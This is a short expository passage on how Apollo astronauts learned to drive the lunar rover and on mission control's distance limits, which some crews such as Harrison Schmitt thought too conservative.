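The astronauts who drove on the Moon adapted much faster. Geologists warned the crew of Apollo 16 about steep drops several metres high, but the astronauts found none. They learned for themselves which hazards to look for. Mission control limited how far crews could drive from the lander so that they could get back if the rover broke down. Some astronauts, including Harrison Schmitt of Apollo 17, came to think these limits were too conservative. No crew had to walk back, but nine safe drives over three missions were too few to show whether they were right.
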